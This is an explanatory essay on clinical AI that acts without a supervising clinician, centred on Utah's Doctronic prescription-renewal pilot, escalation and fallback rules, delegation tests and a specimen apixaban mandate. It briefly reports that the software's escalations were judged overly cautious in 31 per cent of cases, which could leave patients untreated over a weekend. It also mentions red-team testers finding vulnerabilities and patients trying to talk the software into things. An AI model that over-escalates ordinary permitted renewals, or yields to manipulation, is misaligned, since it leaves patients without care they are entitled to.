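# Clinical AI acting without a supervising clinician: delegated authority, escalation and fallback

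## What it means for a clinical system to act alone

Some clinical software now makes decisions that doctors, nurses or pharmacists used to make. It renews prescriptions, adjusts insulin doses or clears test results as normal, and nobody approves the individual decision before it takes effect. This software appeals most where clinicians are scarce, such as at night, in rural districts or in countries with few specialists. The main difficulty is that its rules send some cases to a human, and the same scarcity means there may be nobody available to take them.

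This case is invented but based on the rules of a real programme. At 11:40 on a Saturday night, a man has one tablet left of apixaban, the blood thinner he takes twice a day to prevent a stroke. He has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. He opens an online renewal service. The software confirms his identity, reads the label on his pill bottle from a photograph and checks it against a pharmacy database. The database shows a later prescription, already used up, for the same drug at half the dose. The software's rules do not let it choose between the two doses, so it sends the case to the physician on call. Half an hour later, the physician has not answered.

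If the two records had matched, the software would have sent the renewal to the pharmacy itself. This is *autopilot mode*, in which a system carries out clinical decisions without a clinician approving each one first. It works under *delegated authority*, which is permission to take named clinical actions, granted in advance by a person or body entitled to grant it. The *mandate* is the written statement of that permission and its limits. Sending the case to the physician is *escalation*, which means passing a case from the system to a human who can decide it. The *fallback* is what the system does when it cannot continue normally or cannot reach a human.

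A system has a fallback whether or not its designers wrote one. If a man requests more apixaban and the screen goes on showing a message that a doctor will be in touch, he runs out on Sunday evening, just as he would if the system had refused his request, but nobody has told him to look elsewhere.

The best-known American permission for a clinical system to prescribe alone is in Utah, where software from the telehealth company Doctronic may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah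 and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. In August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in the first of its three phases, with physicians checking the software's work, so the software was not yet prescribing alone.

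### Three ways for a clinician to be absent

Sometimes a clinical system is used where everyone involved knows beforehand that nobody will be on duty. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania and similar settings with CAD4TB, a program that reads chest X-rays. Its makers offer it because it can run without internet access or a trained reader on site. An early validation in Tanzania found that it separated confirmed cases from controls with an area under the curve of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its readings will therefore be wrong, and there is no one to receive an urgent message about a doubtful X-ray.

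The remedy for an empty rota lies in planning. A health service can buy remote cover for certain hours, let the system decide fewer things, or write a fallback that needs no clinician, such as sending every doubtful film for a laboratory test. (Brown and Yamoah work from deployment guides and published studies, not from visits to clinics. Their account is good evidence of how people intend these programs to run and weaker evidence of how often a film really goes unread.)

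In the apixaban case, a physician is on duty and should answer, but she may be asleep or with another patient, or her phone may be dead. The rota can't show when this will happen, so the system has to detect it while there is still time to act. It needs an *acknowledgement*, an explicit signal that a human has taken charge of the case, because delivery shows only that a phone received the message. It also needs a time limit for the acknowledgement and someone else to call if none arrives.

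Utah's published terms cover part of this. The agreement's escalation protocol lets pharmacists and patients call for a physician and lists the conditions under which the software must do so, but it sets no deadline for the physician's reply and no next step if there is no reply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that the tool "stops and hands the case to a person", and that patients in any active pilot can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. That promise is valuable, but it doesn't specify what the patient gets if no physician is available.

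A reviewer who approves cases promptly without looking at them is harder to notice, because a time limit won't catch her. To find her, the service has to measure how long she spends on each case, whether she catches deliberately planted errors, and how many cases an hour it expects her to clear. If the results are poor and the service can't give her more time, it should stop counting her review as a safeguard in the safety case and judge the system as one that acts alone.

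Formal definitions of autonomy can miss cases where human review exists only on paper. Brown and Yamoah call a diagnostic system autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without real-time input from a clinician, produces an output that people are meant to act on, and has no mandatory human review between output and action. Under this definition, a system with mandatory review is not autonomous, even if a tired clinician clicks through the review. Their discussion is better than their definition on this point, because they also worry about review that is missing "by design or by default", and they name workflow pressure as one cause.

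A clinician's name on a prescription doesn't prove that the clinician reviewed the case either. In Utah every renewal carries a physician's name, but that physician may have approved it directly or may only have set the protocol under which the software issued it, without ever seeing the case. The agreement even protects clinicians from disciplinary action when their only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The state has since approved a similar pilot for acne treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription in that pilot will also carry a clinician's name, though no person writes it. In the Doctronic pilot, at least, pharmacists can tell, because the company must mark each renewal as coming from an AI system.

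### Four modes of control

How much a clinician's absence matters depends on what the system does when it gets no reply. Suppose the man's records do match after all, and a renewal is ready at 23:40.

If a physician must approve a prescription before the system sends it, the pharmacy receives nothing until she does, and the patient has to wait while she sleeps. This arrangement is the safest against wrong prescriptions, but it is also the most likely to leave a patient without a prescription he needs.

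If a physician can veto an action within a set time, the software might notify her that it will send a renewal at 12:10 a.m. unless she stops it. If she is asleep, the software sends it. It treats her silence as consent and can't distinguish a physician who read the case and approved from one who never saw it. The veto therefore protects the patient only while someone is awake to use it. If the night shift is reliably unstaffed, I think the veto is of little use as a compromise for those hours.

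If the system acts first and reports afterwards, it sends the renewal at once and lists it for the physician to review in the morning. The physician can still ring the pharmacy before the patient collects his tablets, or ring the patient afterwards. The review can prevent harm only if it happens before the drug does damage, so next-day review suits a drug that takes weeks to cause harm but not one that causes it within an hour.

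If the system acts and reports only exceptions, the physician hears about a prescription renewal only if it meets a criterion such as a possible drug interaction. One physician can then cover thousands of patients. But nobody sees an error that the software doesn't flag, so a human also has to review a random sample of the unflagged cases.

Engineers worked out these distinctions long before medicine needed them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the sea floor, and how the operator's task changes with the degree of automation. Their ten-level scale became standard. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form that most later writers use, which runs from a human doing everything unaided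 to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Prior approval is level five, a timed veto is level six, and acting and then informing the human is level seven. Reporting exceptions comes closest to level nine, where the computer informs the human only if it decides to, although in a clinical system people should write the criterion for what gets reported.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, the software takes the history, checks for interactions and reaches a recommendation, and the physician controls only the last step. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The physician judges the case from what the software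 collected, so if it never asked about black stools, a sign of bleeding, she may have no reason to think of them. Parasuraman and his co-authors made the general point that automation changes what the human does rather than simply removing a task, and can bring new demands for coordination.

Clinical writers have since proposed shorter scales. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use three levels in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of AI agents for medical imaging. An assisted system makes suggestions for a clinician to confirm. A cooperative system breaks a task into steps and uses tools, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous system runs a whole workflow and calls a human only for exceptions, a level that Zhu, Tian and colleagues judge no current system fully reaches. The scale is useful for sorting research but too coarse for the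 problem of the unanswered call. Both lower levels require a clinician's approval before action, and there is no separate level for a timed veto or for a system that reports everything it has done. A system that sends one prescription without approval is also acting alone in the sense that matters to a patient, even if it doesn't run a whole workflow.

### What language models change

Machines have acted alone in medicine for decades, and few people now object to this in principle. Surgeons first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a person in 1980. The device monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a shock when it detects a lethal one. It doesn't wait for approval because the patient would die before anyone could give it. Public automated external defibrillators also analyse the heart's rhythm. Most need a bystander to press the button, but some deliver the shock themselves. Some insulin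 pumps adjust their own dosing.

These devices have narrow inputs and few possible actions. An implanted defibrillator reads the heart's electrical signals and can shock, pace or wait. A system built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, takes in whatever a patient types or photographs. The man with atrial fibrillation might mention chest pain halfway through a question about his tablets, misremember his dose, or try to talk the software into something it should refuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reports that outside testers who deliberately attacked the Doctronic system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops block controlled substances. That seems plausible for typical users, but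 nobody can list in advance everything patients will write, whereas an engineer can list the rhythms a defibrillator must recognise.

Language-model agents can also take a wider range of actions than a defibrillator. Zhu and colleagues describe agents that plan a series of steps, call other programs and work inside hospital record and imaging systems, always with incomplete evidence about the patient's true condition. Each new connection adds something the agent can do, and so something it can do wrongly. Because hardware doesn't limit a language model's actions as it does a defibrillator's, someone has to impose limits from outside, as Utah did with a fixed list of drugs and three permitted durations.

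### Interrupted care against unsupervised action

If the software waits for the physician, the man with one tablet left goes without his blood thinner and may develop a clot. If it renews the old prescription, he may take twice the dose his last doctor intended and bleed.

Doctronic bases its case for the pilot on the first danger. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. These are the company's figures, and Pavelle says the difficulties include being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewal won't fix. The shortage of doctors is easier to establish. The company's proposal to the state cites a newspaper count that found all but five of Utah's counties lacked primary care physicians in at least part of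 the county.

Objectors point to the second danger. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the board's members feared the automatic renewal of drugs that have side effects or interact with other drugs. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

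Continuity here can mean staying on a drug or continuing to see a clinician. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other things. Software that renews on request keeps patients on the drug but may let those visits lapse. Utah limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, which addresses much of this objection if the limit is low.

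The early results do not settle the matter. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit either. Both findings concern a system in which a practitioner had to authorise every renewal. The software may err towards caution: in the first five months, reviewing physicians called 31 per cent of its clinical escalations overly cautious, though the sample was small and the physicians work for Doctronic. An unnecessary escalation does little harm when a doctor answers in ten minutes, but it can leave a patient without treatment for a weekend if nobody answers until Monday.

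Harm from waiting is also easier to overlook. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must report any adverse outcome that results from a renewal. The clause omits outcomes of a refusal or of an escalation that nobody picked up. The office would learn of those through a complaint or from the company's closing report on incidents of harm. A regulator who mainly counts harm from renewals will tend to conclude that waiting is safe.

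Withholding a drug until a physician replies is safe for some drugs but not for others. The Utah list includes both cetirizine, a hay-fever tablet, and apixaban, a blood thinner used to prevent strokes. A delay would leave a patient who needs cetirizine sneezing for a few days, but it might lead to a stroke in a patient who needs apixaban.

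## Choosing which decisions may be made without a clinician

The software follows much the same steps to renew cetirizine as apixaban, but a mistake or delay matters far more with apixaban. "Renewing prescriptions" is therefore too broad a task to delegate as a whole, and a designer has to decide drug by drug, or test result by test result, what the software may do without a clinician.

Whether a system may make a decision without a clinician depends mostly on five questions. Can someone undo the action? Will an error become apparent before it does harm? Does the system have the information it needs for the decision? Are its cases similar to the ones its developers tested it on? Would waiting for a clinician leave the patient worse off?

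### How the tests fail in practice

An act counts as reversible only if a particular person would learn of the mistake and could still correct it. A call to the pharmacy or the patient can undo a prescription renewal, but only if someone knows that something is wrong, and at midnight there may be no such person. Correcting a laboratory report takes a minute, but a patient who has heard that his biopsy was normal stops worrying and may ignore the symptoms that would have brought him back.

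Some errors go unnoticed until they harm the patient. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can lower potassium and sodium in the blood for weeks while the patient feels well. A blood test detects the fall early, but without one, the first sign may be a disturbed heart rhythm or sudden confusion. The time somebody takes to notice and respond to an error must be shorter than the time the error takes to do harm. Designers can easily underestimate the time to notice by counting from when a test could reveal the error, even if nobody has ordered that test.

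Information that exists somewhere is often unavailable when a decision is made. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. So in about one request in fifteen, the software acting alone would have renewed a drug with less information than the physician wanted.

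Most of what the software knows comes from the patient. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state requires it to ask about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment still works. Dr Smith of the Medical Licensing Board objected, according to State of Utah minutes, that the software's assessment can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose. Doctors have the same problem, but they can examine the patient or notice that he is short of breath.

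Developers can also test a system thoroughly on the wrong cases. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its software matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, which the company reviewed itself (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico). Urgent care deals mostly with new, short-lived complaints, so this result is weak evidence of how well the software can judge whether a drug that suited a patient two years ago is still suitable, as it must when renewing prescriptions.

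The pilot's own reviews are better evidence because they concern actual renewals. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. If the classes are broad, these checks may reveal little about any one drug. For example, if "heart and blood pressure" were one class, most of the 250 renewals might be for common blood-pressure tablets and hardly any for a rarer, more dangerous drug.

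A system made of several programs also needs testing as a whole. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on medical systems built from several AI agents. Agents that rarely made up facts when they worked alone did so at rates approaching 14 per cent when the researchers linked them in a chain, because each agent built on the errors of the one before.

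The harm from waiting is harder to show for a given drug than to assert in general. A designer can't use a national estimate of deaths from missed medicines to work out the effect of a weekend without cetirizine or without apixaban. The harm also depends on what else the patient could do, such as asking a pharmacist for an emergency supply.

This last test tends to conflict with the other four, because the drugs for which waiting does the most harm, such as apixaban, also tend to be those for which a wrong renewal does the most harm. I don't think the harm of waiting can excuse a failure on the other tests. It is a reason to spend money, either on passing them, for example by getting a kidney test on file before the prescription runs out, or on paying a physician to work overnight. A task can also be worth giving to the software when waiting does little harm. A patient can wait for cetirizine,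 but if the software handles that renewal, the physician on call has one fewer case to deal with before she gets to the man with one tablet left.

### Letting software clear normal biopsies

Few tasks pass all five tests for every patient, so a designer may want to delegate only some cases within a task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, called autonomous decision support. For each case, written criteria determine whether the software decides alone, a clinician decides without seeing any prediction, or a clinician decides with the prediction visible.

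Earlier schemes mostly sorted cases by the software's confidence. One, CoDoc, accepts the software's answer when confidence is high and leaves the case to a clinician when it is low. Jia and colleagues object that some answers, such as a finding of cancer, are too important to leave to software even when its confidence is high. Other researchers let software report chest X-rays only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. A retrospective breast-screening study by Leibig and colleagues combined that approach with a warning to radiologists when they seemed to have missed a lesion. Compared with radiologists working unaided, sensitivity (the share of real disease found) rose by 2.6 per cent and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) by 1.0 per cent, although raising one usually lowers the other.

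Jia and colleagues want the criteria to include six factors: the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the software's confidence, the software's known errors, and humans' known errors. The design team first asks whether the task suits delegation. They think reading images does because it depends less on the patient's wider circumstances, but intensive care mostly doesn't because patients there vary so much and change so quickly. The team then specifies the software's inputs and outputs and which patients it may handle. Finally, the team uses the other five factors together to write the routing rules, which it revisits whenever the software changes.

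Their worked example is COBIx, a program that reads microscope slides of biopsies from the colon and rectum. The routing would go like this:

1. The slide must come from an adult's colon or rectum and carry the standard stain. A quality check removes slides that are blurred or folded, that hold too little tissue, or that include tissue from the small bowel or anus. A pathologist reads those.
2. If the patient has had a transplant, or the doctor suspects graft-versus-host disease, a pathologist reads the slide. The disease is so rare that COBIx hasn't learned to detect it.
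3. COBIx marks out the glands and other structures, measures their features and labels the slide normal or abnormal. It sorts abnormal slides by whether they show a growth and whether they are urgent. Even a small area of cancer makes the whole slide abnormal.
4. If the program's confidence falls below a threshold, a pathologist reads the slide and may ask to see the prediction. If the program is confident that the slide is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the prediction in view.
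5. If the program is confident that the slide is normal, the system checks what the endoscopist saw during the procedure. If the bowel looked normal to the endoscopist too, the system issues the report and no pathologist sees the slide. If it looked abnormal, a pathologist does.

The confidence threshold works only if the program's scores match its accuracy, so that it is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9. Neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers, especially on unfamiliar material, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the endoscopy check the most valuable step, because the endoscopist looked at the bowel itself and is unlikely to repeat the program's mistake. But in microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic diarrhoea, the bowel usually looks normal through the endoscope and only the biopsy shows the disease. If COBIx missed it, the endoscopy check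 would probably not catch the error. A careful team would send every biopsy taken for chronic diarrhoea to a pathologist.

Between 30 and 40 per cent of large-bowel biopsies are normal, so that is roughly the ceiling on the *autonomous share*, the fraction of cases that the system decides without a human. Large-bowel biopsies make up a tenth of a laboratory's tissue requests, so the ceiling is only 3 or 4 per cent of all requests. The saving in pathologists' time is smaller still, because normal slides are the quickest to read. Jia and colleagues also worry about training, because pathologists learn on easy cases and may begin to see disease where there is none if they rarely see normal tissue.

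This is a proposed design, and no trial has tested the full routing. Two of the people who wrote the proposal, David Snead and Simon Graham, co-founded and hold shares in Histofy, a pathology-software company, and a third works sessions for it. The reasoning holds up without their authority, but a hospital would want error rates from someone with no stake in the result.

### A device that already decides alone

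The US Food and Drug Administration authorised a device for autonomous use in April 2018, although Jia and colleagues wrote that regulators had approved none. The device, IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), examines photographs of the retina in a primary-care clinic and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. Retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the eye that can lead to blindness. No eye specialist looks at the photographs before the device reports its result. Patients with a positive result are sent to a specialist, and those with a negative result return for new photographs in a year.

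Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company that developed the device, and his colleagues published its main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the software, and an independent reading centre judged each patient from wider photographs and retinal scans. The software gave an answer for 96.1 per cent of the patients whom the centre could judge, so it could decide nearly all of these cases without a clinician. Its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent.

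The device therefore missed about one in eight people who had the disease. Retinopathy usually advances slowly, so the software has a second chance to find it in next year's photograph. The device passes the test for a visible error only because of that second photograph, so a clinic that relies on it also needs someone to follow up with patients who miss their appointments. The trial resembled real use unusually closely, since the company tested the device on the kind of patient, and with the kind of staff, that it was meant for.

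### How Utah chose its drugs

Renewing a prescription depends much more on the patient's history than reading a retinal photograph, which requires little besides the image. Utah tried to limit that dependence by restricting which drugs could be renewed without a clinician. Doctronic's clinical team drew up the list, independent pharmacists reviewed it and the state approved it, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, which named 190 drugs in March 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) added in a memorandum of 6 May that several Utah-licensed doctors or pharmacists had examined the list with the state's licensing division and recommended removing several riskier drugs, which were removed before launch.

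The office says it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion doesn't match the list of permitted drugs, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone replacement whose dose doctors normally set by regular blood tests. The list also includes spironolactone and furosemide, diuretics that can disturb potassium levels. Metformin and five statins are on it too, though the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. Doctronic's page mentions only the other three exclusions.

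A list of drug names can also be too imprecise. The pilot's list includes ketorolac, a painkiller that its American label limits to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, yet the pilot's shortest renewal is 30 days. The software may well refuse such a request, but the list does not require it to. A safer entry would give the drug, the condition it treats, the permitted doses and the longest supply.

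### Dispensing records against full health records

The software checks a patient's history against Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have supplied. Critics wanted Utah to require the patient's full health record as well, which could help in the case of the two apixaban doses. For atrial fibrillation, doctors halve the usual dose if the patient meets two of three conditions, which are being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a blood test that suggests poor kidney function. The dispensing record shows that the dose was halved, but the health record might also show that the patient's kidneys were failing at the time and whether they have recovered since.

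The office accepts that the fuller record is better but doesn't insist on it, for three main reasons. First, much ordinary care is given without one. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they don't know, covering clinicians work through queues of requests without looking closely at each, and pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Second, requiring a fuller record would exclude patients with no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1 per cent of Utah's adults. Third, the office believes the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most.

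The first reason shows that the state tolerates renewals based on little information elsewhere, but the office gives no figure for how many patients those renewals harm. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that past results are most informative to a prescriber in long-term illness. The point about access is stronger, because a strict rule would exclude the patients with the fewest other ways to get a prescription. The claim about the list is weak as long as the list contains levothyroxine and spironolactone.

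The office considered three options: allow Doctronic to renew a prescription only with a health record or after a free telehealth appointment, have it recommend both and record the patient's reason for declining, or change nothing. It chose the second. That seems right to me for a hay-fever tablet. But when a drug's safe dose depends on a blood test, recording why the patient declined doesn't provide the test result.

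The Utah Medical Licensing Board would go further than any of the three options. It holds that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and it wants a licensed practitioner to do it. The state replied that the software already carries out such an assessment. The disagreement is over whether a questionnaire and a dispensing record amount to an assessment, and the answer is surely different for cetirizine than for apixaban.

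### The conditions proposed in May 2026

The office went some way towards accepting this in the same memorandum. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised particular drugs in public, it proposed special conditions for four groups:

- Flecainide, which steadies the heartbeat but can itself provoke dangerous rhythms, should come off the list, and so should other drugs of its kind.
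- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all make bleeding more likely, the software should ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. The first supply should last 30 days, a physician should see the patient at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and current laboratory results should be on file before any release.
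- The software should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids. A patient on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and then every three months, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands.
- For chlorthalidone, the company should have a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician should see the patient at day 90.

Where these conditions apply the tests, they apply them well. The questions about bleeding are meant to catch an error before it does serious harm, and the blood panel provides information that a dispensing record lacks. For the blood thinners, the laboratory requirement is also much stricter than the soft rule on health records, because a patient who declines to share his results can't get the drug this way.

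But the conditions were based on the complaints, which didn't cover the whole list. Ticagrelor, which prevents clots much as clopidogrel does, was on the March list but has no special conditions. Neither does hydrochlorothiazide, a close relative of chlorthalidone that can lower potassium and sodium in the same way. If the office had asked the same questions about each of the 190 drugs, it would probably have caught both.

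There is little public evidence of what the state adopted. Undated slides for the licensing board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list "One drug removed from formulary", a clarified process for certain drugs, and better requirements on health records and continuity of care. HealthDay reports that two drugs were removed. Neither source names the drugs or says whether Doctronic must now follow the requirements for blood tests and physician visits. Flecainide is the most likely to have been removed, because it is the only drug the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed by name to remove outright. The office could make the blood tests and physician visits binding without a new contract, because it can amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing.

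The state's October 2026 agreements are narrower in some respects. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI may renew maintenance drugs only for stable adults, and that its software must screen them for suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's software may start a treatment, which Doctronic's may not, but only for mild to moderate acne and only with eight creams and gels. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who directs the policy office, called acne "comparatively low risk". His reasoning is sound, because redness and peeling show early and the patient can stop using the cream. A first prescription for an acne cream can be safer to delegate than the renewal of a blood thinner.

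### Four tasks scored

The scores below are judgements that assume no clinician is on duty. The blood-pressure drug is amlodipine, which needs no routine blood tests, and the screening image is a retinal photograph of a person with diabetes.

| Test | Renewing amlodipine | Renewing apixaban | Clearing a normal retinal photograph | Starting an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can undo it | Yes: the patient can stop or change the tablet | Partly: he can stop the tablet, but nobody can undo a stroke or a brain bleed | Yes, if the patient comes back next year | Partly: he can stop, but harm may come in the first weeks |
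| An error shows before it harms | Usually, if he measures his blood pressure at home | Often not: the first sign may be a stroke or a major bleed | Not to the patient, but the next photograph may show it in time | Unreliably: a patient may not recognise mania or worsening suicidal thoughts |
| The system has the information | Mostly, with a recent blood-pressure reading | Only with a recent kidney test, his weight and the reason for the dose | Yes, and it can reject a poor photograph | No: the diagnosis rests on a long history, including any past mania |
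| Cases resemble those tested | Only after physicians have checked enough renewals of this drug | Only after separate checks on blood thinners | Yes, for adults with no known retinopathy | No: results from renewals don't carry over to first prescriptions |
| Waiting has a real cost | Moderate, over days | High, within a day or so | Moderate: many people never reach a specialist | Low overnight, since the drug takes weeks to work, but a patient in crisis needs a person at once |
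| Decision | Delegate, with a recent reading | Delegate only with current results on file and no warning signs | Delegate, with a recall system | Leave to a clinician |

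## Writing the mandate and saying who answers for it

A decision such as "delegate apixaban only with current results on file" has no force until someone writes it down where the software's engineers, the physician on call and, if something goes wrong, a court can read it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a working example of such a mandate, and designers can learn as much from its gaps as from its terms.

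### What a mandate has to contain

The mandate first lists the acts the system may perform and rules out all others. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does this well, with a fixed drug list and three permitted durations. Its criteria for patients are looser and mostly administrative, requiring Utah residency, a confirmed identity and a matching prescription. The state was stricter with Nolla Health's acne software. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne or organ impairment. The stricter approach is better because a patient can meet the administrative criteria and still have a condition, such as failing kidneys, that can make a drug unsafe.

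Caps on dose and duration need numbers. Doctronic's protocol limits how many times a patient may renew before seeing a clinician, but it describes the limit only as "based on the accepted standard of care", which is too vague for an engineer to program or an auditor to check.

The mandate also has to specify which data the system needs and what counts as having them. Doctronic's software asks patients whether they have completed the appropriate monitoring tests. A "yes" shows that the tests were done but doesn't give the results. A better clause would specify the test, its oldest acceptable date and the range of results within which the system may act.

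Doctronic's agreement requires it to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, mark each renewal for the pharmacist and send the state monthly counts of accepted and refused requests. It does not require Doctronic to notify the doctor who first prescribed the drug, although sending a message would take almost no effort. That doctor may have allowed no refills so that the patient would come back, and may now prescribe a second medicine without knowing that the patient still takes the first.

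Authority should also expire automatically. Doctronic's lasts for 12 months from signing, and the state has to make a new decision to extend it, which gives someone a reason to look at the evidence.

Finally, someone must be able to suspend the system. Either the state office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but nobody else has that power. The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for a suspension, and the state declined. The newer Utah pilots in which software starts a treatment also have an automatic trigger. The company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the software then stops acting alone while physicians go back to reviewing every case. That is an improvement, but a pharmacist who notices three wrong doses overnight needs to be able to stop the renewals herself.

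### A specimen for one drug

This specimen covers apixaban. It is an illustration, and a real service's physicians and pharmacists would have to set the numbers.

1. The system may renew an existing apixaban prescription at the dose last dispensed and send it to the patient's pharmacy. It may not start the drug or change the dose.
2. It may do this for adults who take apixaban for atrial fibrillation. It may not do it for anyone who is pregnant or on dialysis, or who has a mechanical heart valve or severe liver disease.
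3. The dose must be 5 mg or 2.5 mg twice a day, and each supply lasts 30 days. After three supplies, a physician must see the patient before the system may renew again.
4. The system must have a pharmacy record that matches the bottle; a weight, blood count and kidney test from the past six months that fit the dose; and the patient's answers that day about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations.
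5. If any item is missing, conflicts with another or shows a warning sign, the system has no authority to renew. It must call the physician on duty and, if she doesn't acknowledge the call in time, follow the attached fallback.
6. On the same day, the system must tell the pharmacy, the patient and his usual doctor that software issued the renewal, and on what data.
7. The physician on duty, or any pharmacist who receives a renewal, may suspend apixaban renewals at once. Only the medical director may restart them. Any change to the software suspends this mandate until the service has repeated its tests.
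8. This mandate ends six months after signature. The medical director answers for its terms, the software company for any departure from them, and the service for keeping a physician on duty.

The man with one tablet left falls under clause 5 because his two records conflict, so what happens next depends on the call and the fallback. Under clause 7, if the pharmacist has misread the situation, every patient who asks for apixaban that night waits unnecessarily. To limit that risk, the clause lets her suspend one drug but not the whole service.

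### Standing orders and nurse-run protocols

Most of these clauses have precedents in how doctors already delegate to nurses and pharmacists. In an American hospital, a *standing order* lets a nurse give a flu vaccine, or adjust a heparin drip according to a blood result, without calling a doctor each time. Medicare's hospital rules require medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve such orders, base them on recognised guidelines and review them regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also promptly sign the order in the record.

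Britain's version, the *patient group direction*, is even closer to a mandate for software. It allows nurses, pharmacists and other registered professionals to supply a medicine to any patient who fits written criteria. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list what a direction must contain, and a designer could reasonably start from that list. It includes who is eligible and who isn't, the dose and the maximum quantity, when to seek a doctor's advice, what records to keep and when the direction expires.

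Pharmacists even have authority designed for when the prescriber is absent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites a Utah rule that lets a pharmacist supply a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission if the patient is using it and the pharmacy has it on file. The supply may cover 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed. Most American states allow something similar when the pharmacist has made a good-faith effort to reach the prescriber and failed. The whole mandate can be stated in a sentence or two because a trained person will fill in everything it leaves out.

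### How much authority bedside doctors gave a remote team

Remote intensive care is a closer parallel, because the clinicians with delegated authority aren't in the room. In the early 2000s, American hospitals began connecting their intensive-care units to distant control rooms, where specialist doctors and nurses watched monitors, received automatic alerts and could speak to the ward by video. The patient's own doctor usually decided how much the remote team was allowed to do.

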